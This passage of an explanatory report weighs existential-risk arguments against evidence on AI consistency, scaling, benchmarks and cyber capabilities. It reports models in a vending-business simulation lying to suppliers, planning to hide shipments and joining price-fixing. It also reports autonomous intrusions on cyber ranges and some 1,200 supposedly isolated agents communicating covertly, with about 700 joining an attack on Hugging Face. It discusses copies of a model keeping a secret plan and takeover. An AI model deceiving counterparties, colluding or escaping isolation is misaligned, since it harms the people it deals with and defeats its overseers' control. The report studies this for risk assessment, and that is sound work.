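Critics have mainly questioned whether answers like these measure a lasting property of the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell studied similar surveys of models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and found that the results were very sensitive to how the questions were presented. *Utility Engineering* can hide some of this sensitivity because it asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always chose "A" would therefore look indifferent rather than erratic. The model also had no way to answer that it valued two outcomes equally.

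A consistent ranking is not the same as a goal that guides behaviour. Someone could rank 500 films without contradiction and never go to the cinema. The open questions come closer to testing behaviour, but the models still only had to state a choice, and even the largest models' choices differed from what their utilities predicted up to 40% of the time. The study is good evidence that larger models give more orderly answers about their preferences, but much weaker evidence that a model would work over a long run to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

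These results are compatible with the Hot Mess findings. They come from asking models for single-letter answers and averaging over many of them, whereas Hot Mess examined models reasoning and acting at length. A model may have a fairly stable preference on average but follow it erratically in individual long runs.

### Doing the same thing twice

Companies that deploy agents care about consistency for ordinary commercial reasons. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, devised twelve measures of four qualities that engineers look for in fields such as aviation and nuclear power: how consistent an agent is, how it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures, and how bad those failures are. For consistency of outcome, they repeat each task, take the success rate *p* for that task, and average

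(2*p* − 1)²

over all the tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task, while another always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 0.36 for consistency and the second scores 1.

The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, the test of general assistants. Models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that timed out, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a problem in more ways.

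Part of this inconsistency has little to do with goals. The score also counts whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order and uses a similar amount of computing each time, and an agent could vary in both while pursuing the same goal. Agents in the study tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean their goals were unstable. The study used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, so it is also unclear how far the results extend.

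Newer models did get better at estimating their own chance of success, and they broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that developers trained for these qualities on purpose, and they want developers to do the same for consistency. They also warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users never intended.

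### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* is a longer test of consistency from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI models run businesses. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model depends on notes and reminders to keep track of its plans.

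Early agents were bad at running businesses. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a real shop in its San Francisco office. Claude lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. That August, Andon Labs judged its own agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses alone (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The scores from September 2026, some of which come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), are averages over five or six runs.

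| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the top score. Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test, recalled the research paper about it and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also placed orders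 too small to earn wholesale prices. A low score can therefore reflect excessive suspicion rather than a failure to keep pursuing the goal.

Some of the models made money dishonestly, which is at least as relevant as how much they made. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six games. These failures fit the description of bias, since the misconduct recurred and served the profit the models had been told to maximize. The misconduct wasn't inevitable. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, and that Claude Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time.

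Inc. Russia reported that the researchers urged caution about an earlier round of results because the models had identified the setting as a simulation. A model might lie to an imaginary supplier but not to a real one. Andon Labs has since begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which tests AI systems on real businesses that they invent themselves. Eight of these businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes the same day, had made eleven sales in total, and all eight were losing money. New businesses often lose money at first, so this is weak evidence of incompetence, but it shows that earning a profit in the simulation doesn't guarantee one outside it.

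### Goals written in ordinary language

The vending machine agents received their goal in a few English sentences. The philosophers Simon Goldstein, a co-author of *AI Survival Stories*, and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this is a reason for optimism. They discuss agents that use a language model to reason but store their goals, beliefs and plans as text. Older agents learned their goals from rewards, which can go wrong in ways nobody notices. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game and learned to go round in circles instead of finishing the race. The developer of a language agent can write "finish the race", and people can read the agent's plans to see whether it has understood the goal.

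This argument supports critics of Carlsmith's third premise, that it is difficult to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. The vending machine results partly support it too. Andon Labs could show that models lied on purpose because the models wrote out their invented prices in plain English, as Grok did with its policy of concealment. An agent that stored its plans as unlabelled numbers would have been much harder to catch.

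But a written goal is only one input to the model, and the model's weights determine what it does with that input. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote before reasoning models, which developers train with rewards much like those that produced the boat's unintended behavior. A model trained this way could acquire tendencies that appear nowhere in its instructions. Kambhampati's warning that written reasoning may not record how a model reached its answer applies here too. The instruction "maximize profits" was clear, but it didn't mention honesty, which most shop owners would take for granted. Ordinary language makes it easier to state a goal and to notice some kinds of misconduct, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue the goal as its author meant it.

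### Accidents or conspiracies?

If AI systems stay inconsistent, they will be bad at carrying out secret plans together. Suppose a plan depends on 20 copies of a model keeping a secret, and each has a 5% chance of giving it away. The chance that they all keep it is only 36% (0.95²⁰), and a longer plan gives each copy more chances to reveal the secret. However, not every copy has to take part. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face break-in. Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherence would be obvious throughout development, whereas a coherent system with a hidden goal might cooperate until it turned on people.

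Accidents could still be severe, particularly where one system controls something dangerous or many systems share a fault. But accidents seldom adapt to the people trying to stop them, and permanently disempowering people who resist seems to require something that does. The inconsistency of current systems is therefore a fair reason to assign lower probabilities to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises when applying them to similar systems.

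Current agents' inconsistency is a poor reason to expect those premises to stay improbable. Businesses lose money on agents that forget their plans or behave differently when a customer rephrases a request, so developers are working to remove the same inconsistency that makes agents bad at conspiring. Better notes, error correction and steadier behavior on long tasks would help an agent carry out its instructions, but would help equally with any other aim it had acquired. Commercial training also rewards agents for obeying rules, and Rabanser and colleagues measured a fall in violations, which suggests that this can work. Whether greater consistency raises the risk depends on whether developers make agents reliable faster than they learn to give them the right goals.

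Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment. Current measurements can't show whether that has happened, because they record how steadily models do what someone asked and give very little evidence about what a model would keep pursuing without being asked.

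## Will the limits yield to more scale, or is a different design needed?

The tests described so far measure existing models, but Carlsmith's first premise covers anything people could build by 2070. Scaling optimists expect present methods to remove most of the limits as developers add computing power, data and training. Some of them worry about existential risk because they expect the limits to disappear. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus think some limits come from the design of language models and will remain however large the models become.

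### What scaling laws predict

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, or prediction error, falls smoothly as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computing power. Two years later, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A 2024 reanalysis corrected the constants but kept the form of the equation.

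DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Increasing both numbers tenfold takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would then rise from about 14% to 16%.

The last improvements in prediction may be the most valuable, even though they look small for the added scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective story that ends with the name of the culprit. To predict that one word, a model must follow the clues.

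The formula predicts a model's loss, not which abilities the model will have at that loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, but some test scores were harder to predict. On one test, earlier models had become worse with size at judging whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of its outcome. GPT-4 reversed that trend. The formula also assumes a supply of new text for training. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up publicly available human writing between 2026 and 2032.

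### What reinforcement learning added

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems lets a model improve without more human writing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this by taking a model already trained on text and applying only this kind of training, with no worked examples to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71.0% of the problems in a high-school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before the reinforcement learning.

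Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce. The study used fairly small models, so longer training of larger ones might add new abilities. Even if it doesn't, greater reliability is a large gain for an agent that has to get hundreds of steps right, though it would help much less with a problem that needs an idea the model never produces.

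Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say who was right about scale. A skeptic who said in 2023 that larger language models would never plan could point out that the models that later planned had also been trained differently. An optimist could reply that they were still the same kind of network. Developers have never relied on size alone, so the practical question is how large the next change has to be.

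### The record of predictions

Optimists can point to many limits that critics declared and models then overcame. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that pushing a table moves an object resting on it, and that a model trained on text would never learn this, even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots correctly said that the object would move. Language models also overcame the Winograd schemas, and the best ones now rival classical planners at formal planning problems.

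A list of limits that AI has overcome leaves out the predictions of progress that failed. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Lists of either kind are selective, and they mostly show that people are bad at predicting which tasks AI will master next.

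Critics also object that once someone writes a test for a declared limit, developers may improve the score more than the ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call one version of this "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves. They were criticising the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra at first scored no higher than the model it replaced, and it did worse on some tasks, including long-context reasoning. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI explained the changing figures more innocently, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

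Test questions can also leak into training data, as probably happened with the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters. The largest gains have come where a program can check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same model completed only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which include work such as animation, where no short program can decide whether a client would accept the result.

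Another objection is that models stop learning when their training ends, a criticism that The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* attributes to LeCun. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it retains what it discovers during a task only as text, and it can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Text can also leave out much of what was learned, just as a handover note doesn't contain everything an employee has learned in six months on the job.

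### A test designed to defeat memorisation

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, anticipated several of these objections in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

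His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule changes the first grid into the second, such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow". The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

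Language models did badly for five years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o about 5%. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained that version on most of the public practice puzzles, which was their intended use but made the score harder to interpret. Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and o3 solved about 3% of them. By November, the best entry in a competition with a tight limit on computing costs had reached 24%. A year later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

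The foundation found signs that training data explained part of the rise. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's scheme for matching numbers to colours in its written reasoning, although the instructions had not mentioned it. The scored puzzles were still new to the model, so it couldn't have memorised the answers, but the test's format was already familiar.

### Games without instructions

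ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, work out what counts as winning, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level, so a system that tries everything at random earns little.

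The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people solved every game, though not everyone solved all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

| 2026 | Best model tested | Score with ARC Prize's own set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
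| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure, which Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, has been revised. At the launch, The Decoder reported a best result of 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With either figure, models went from near zero to more than 50% in about six months.

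### One model, two scores

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and blamed two features of the official harness, the software that passes a game's state to the model and carries out its moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn from only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

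ARC Prize replied that a single standard set-up keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation tested it with both the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
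|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in visible text, which the harness can keep. With the adapter, even the run without private reasoning beat the best Standard result by 34 points, so memory of the game seems to have mattered more than the amount of thought before each move.

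OpenAI describes ARC-AGI-3 as "saturated" based on the 99.9% score. The Next Web objects that an assembled system achieved this score, while OpenAI sells a model. It adds that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the official harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large rise. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both results.

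The Standard score is better for measuring progress between models, but the adapter score is at least as relevant to judging what an AI agent can do, because an agent is always a model plus the program around it, and any developer can switch on the two settings. The dispute also bears on the objection that models stop learning after training. Astra's weights did not change while it played, yet it learned each game well enough to beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. A good record can apparently substitute for lasting learning within a single game, though it is much harder to say whether it could do so over six months in a job.

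Other companies have since come close to the higher score. By late November, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't show which harness was used, but its score for the original GPT-6 is the one obtained with the adapter, so the new scores probably shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. Smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that inferring a rule from examples and discovering one by acting are different abilities.

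Astra's notes partly show how it succeeded. It wrote down where the objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make, in a compact notation of its own. When the foundation let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is a world model in the sense the risk argument requires, because Astra used it to predict the effects of actions it had not yet taken. It is also strong evidence against the claim that a language model can only replay its training data.

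It is unclear how far the ability extends. The games have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite end, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. They are also well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can score them. A developer could generate thousands of similar games to train on, and we couldn't tell from the scores alone whether anyone had.

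### Predicting the world instead of words

LeCun thinks the present approach will fail in the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world from watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun often supports this by estimating that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, which carry roughly two million bytes a second, over about 16,000 waking hours. The largest language models train on about as much text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

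LeCun's calculation counts bytes, but most of the bytes in a child's view of a living room repeat those of a moment before. Children born blind also grow up with ordinary common sense, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential. LeCun's stronger point is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, so a network that tries to predict every pixel wastes computation.

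His alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of the system, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. Another part, the predictor, sees part of the video and predicts the representation of the rest. Training reduces

error = | *P*(*E*(visible part)) − *E′*(hidden part) |,

where *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor and *E′* a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the error depends only on representations, the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the car. The obvious way to cheat would be to give every video the same representation, which would make prediction perfect and useless. The separate copy, which training doesn't adjust directly, prevents this in practice.

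Such a model can be used for planning if its predictor also takes an action as input. A robot then works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the camera's current view and a picture of the goal into representations.
2. The system tries out many possible sequences of movements in the predictor.
3. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. The robot makes the first movement, and the system plans again from the new view.

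V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team at Meta released in June 2025, is the most thorough test of the idea so far. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then added actions using less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. In two laboratories not included in its training data, it controlled an arm that picked up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, and the system was sensitive to camera position. Meta also released a test of telling physically possible videos from impossible ones. People were nearly always right, while the best video models, including V-JEPA 2, did little better than chance.

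LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. The News International reports that the company wants to build systems that have persistent memory and can reason and plan, starting with industries such as manufacturing and biomedicine. In March 2026 the company gave no date for a first model. The approach is promising, but nothing published so far shows that it outperforms language models on the general abilities LeCun says they will never reach.

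### Robots, cars and household plans

Robots and cars do well in places that engineers have prepared for them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Google developed its robotics models from the Gemini language models, so this is some evidence that the current approach can extend to physical tasks. But work on a factory line consists of the same few tasks all day, and an error rate of one part in 25 would be too high for a human sorter.

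LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, began work in 2009. By September 2025, its cars had covered 127 million miles with no one at the wheel, and the company calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. The cars drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped, and they use sensors that human drivers lack. So a machine can drive more safely than a person even if it learns far more slowly.

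Slow learning is less of a handicap for software than for people. Every teenager has to spend the 20 hours learning to drive, but a company that has trained one driving system can copy it into every car. Slow learning is still a handicap when there is no time to collect data, as in a new kind of emergency.

In *Plan-Bench* (October 2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the reasoning a household robot would need, but not its movements. (The test is unrelated to PlanBench's blocks problems.) They put 699 questions to 28 models that accept images. The questions covered space, the order of events and plans of several steps, such as how to rearrange objects under restrictions. Random guessing would score 6.5%.

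| Model | Spatial | Temporal | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 46.4% |

Four of these five models did worst on spatial questions, which involve mirrors, hidden objects and several views of one room. This fits LeCun's diagnosis. The averages also hide weaknesses that would be unacceptable in a robot. Kimi K3 got only 10% of the questions about rearranging objects right, and Qwen3.8-Max got 38% right when it had to keep count of objects across a series of images.

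The same results also contain the best evidence for the optimists. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 20.2% with 2 billion weights to 49.2% with 9 billion and 55.9% with 27 billion. Training mattered even more than size, since the older Qwen3-VL scored only 17.9% with 8 billion weights. A gain of about 30 points between models of similar size from the same developer doesn't suggest a hard limit. All 28 models were older than GPT-6 Astra, so 75% is probably no longer the best achievable score.

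### What researchers expect

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Critics often cite this figure, and it does show that doubts about scale are common among experts. However, the 475 respondents were self-selected, and about two-thirds were academics. The question also did not define "current approaches", so someone who included reinforcement learning, tools and memory could answer differently from someone who thought only of larger text predictors. Some respondents may also have changed their minds, since they answered before most of the models discussed here existed.

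A larger survey shows why the 76% figure is weak evidence about dates. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The AI Impacts survey and the one that produced the 76% figure asked different people different questions, but their results are compatible, because researchers can think that scaling won't be enough and still expect someone to find what is missing within a few decades.

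In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that models generalise far worse than people do. But he still expected a system that learns like a human, and then surpasses humans, in five to 20 years.

### Would a new design take long?

Some past advances in AI took hold quickly and others slowly. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT was using it five years later. Reasoning models spread faster still, with DeepSeek publishing its own version about four months after OpenAI announced o1. But researchers had the basic method for training neural networks with several layers by 1986 and didn't show how well it worked on photographs until 2012. For most of that time, they lacked enough data and computing power. Both would now be available for a new design, unless it required something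 quite different, such as years of experience in a robot's body.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. AMI Labs raised its billion dollars before it had a product, and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025. Funding on this scale lets researchers try ideas that a university could not afford, but it doesn't ensure that any will work. LeCun's proposal has been public since 2022 and has not displaced the language models he criticises.

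AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. It sped up one component of Gemini's training software by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In the company's 2025 framework, "high" meant roughly that a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and its agents still needed human help with over half of the longer research tasks they completed.

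How much this shortens the search depends on what takes the time. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole takes

(1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*

of the original time. Suppose that a new design would take ten years without AI, and that AI makes coding and experiments five times faster. If these account for 80% of the work, the search takes 3.6 years. If most of the time goes on waiting for large training runs or for a good idea, so that AI speeds up only 40% of the work, it takes 6.8 years. The critics' point about checkable answers applies here as well. AlphaEvolve could improve software because a test showed at once which version was faster, but nobody has a quick test for whether an odd new idea will lead to common sense ten years later.

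A critic who expects a new design therefore has to estimate how soon it will come. Let *s* be the probability that present methods make APS systems feasible by 2070, and *d* the probability that a new design does so if they don't. The probability of feasibility is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*.

A reader who gives present methods only a 10% chance of succeeding (*s*), and a new design 50% (*d*), arrives at 55% overall, not far below Carlsmith's 65%. To get down to 28%, the reader would have to lower *d* to 20%, which means giving more than four decades of well-funded research an 80% chance of failing. The evidence about language models in this dispute is almost entirely about *s*.

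The designs that critics recommend could make the first premise more likely to be true. LeCun wants systems that predict the effects of possible actions and choose the actions that best serve an objective, which is close to Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning. He expects to make such systems safe by building limits into their objectives. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, also wants world models for safety, but he would put them in ordinary software outside the neural network, where they could block harmful actions. He argues that nobody can test a large network well enough to trust it in new situations. He says the outside model would have to cover people and institutions as well as physics, because much of the harm an AI system could do is social. Nobody has built such a model, and an AI system that had one could also use it to plan.

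## Could a system with these limits still cause a catastrophe?

Critics who argue that the limits of AI systems make existential risk low usually assume that a system needs roughly human-level general competence to be that dangerous. If they are wrong, a system could cause a catastrophe before anyone works out how to give it common sense or steady goals.

### Superhuman at Go and easy to beat

A system can be very strong at a task and still have a gross blind spot in it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They trained a second program purely to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without playing Go well. Its most effective trick is to let KataGo build a ring around a group of the second program's stones, then surround the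 ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

The trick also worked against other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the trick to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three repairs: training on positions that contained the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

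People resisting a powerful AI system could look for a similar blind spot to exploit, but if the system had already escaped, they might get only a few attempts. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo on their own computers as often as they liked, and a developer can do the same with its own model.

KataGo must also answer every move on one board, where a single blunder can lose the game. But a hacker can choose the target, abandon an attempt that fails and try somewhere else. Blind spots are therefore a bigger problem for an AI system that guards a network than for one that attacks it. The failed repairs also raise a safety concern, because developers who train a model to avoid harmful behaviour may likewise fix only the cases they know about.

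### The best-measured dangerous skill

Researchers have measured AI's ability to attack computer networks more thoroughly than most other dangerous skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into and take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

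Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May, including the first success on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In December, AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy.

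| 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

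GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every run it finished. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the designers spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

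The models received only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. This partly answers the doubt left by formal planning tests, because the models had to discover which actions were available as well as put them in order. GPT-6 Astra did this even though it completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A model can therefore be very good at a dangerous skill without being able to do most ordinary jobs.

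However, the ranges were easier than a real attack in some important ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human security team was watching. On Zero Energy, a configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

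Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) supports his caution. Irregular, which tests AI models' cyber skills, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious weaknesses but made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A takeover would require both breaking in and avoiding notice. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but scored about the same for evasion (52% compared with 51%).

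### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, researchers got evidence from a real intrusion that no simulation could have provided. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was told to obtain a secret string of characters by using a specific flaw in a program, and not to use any other approach.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

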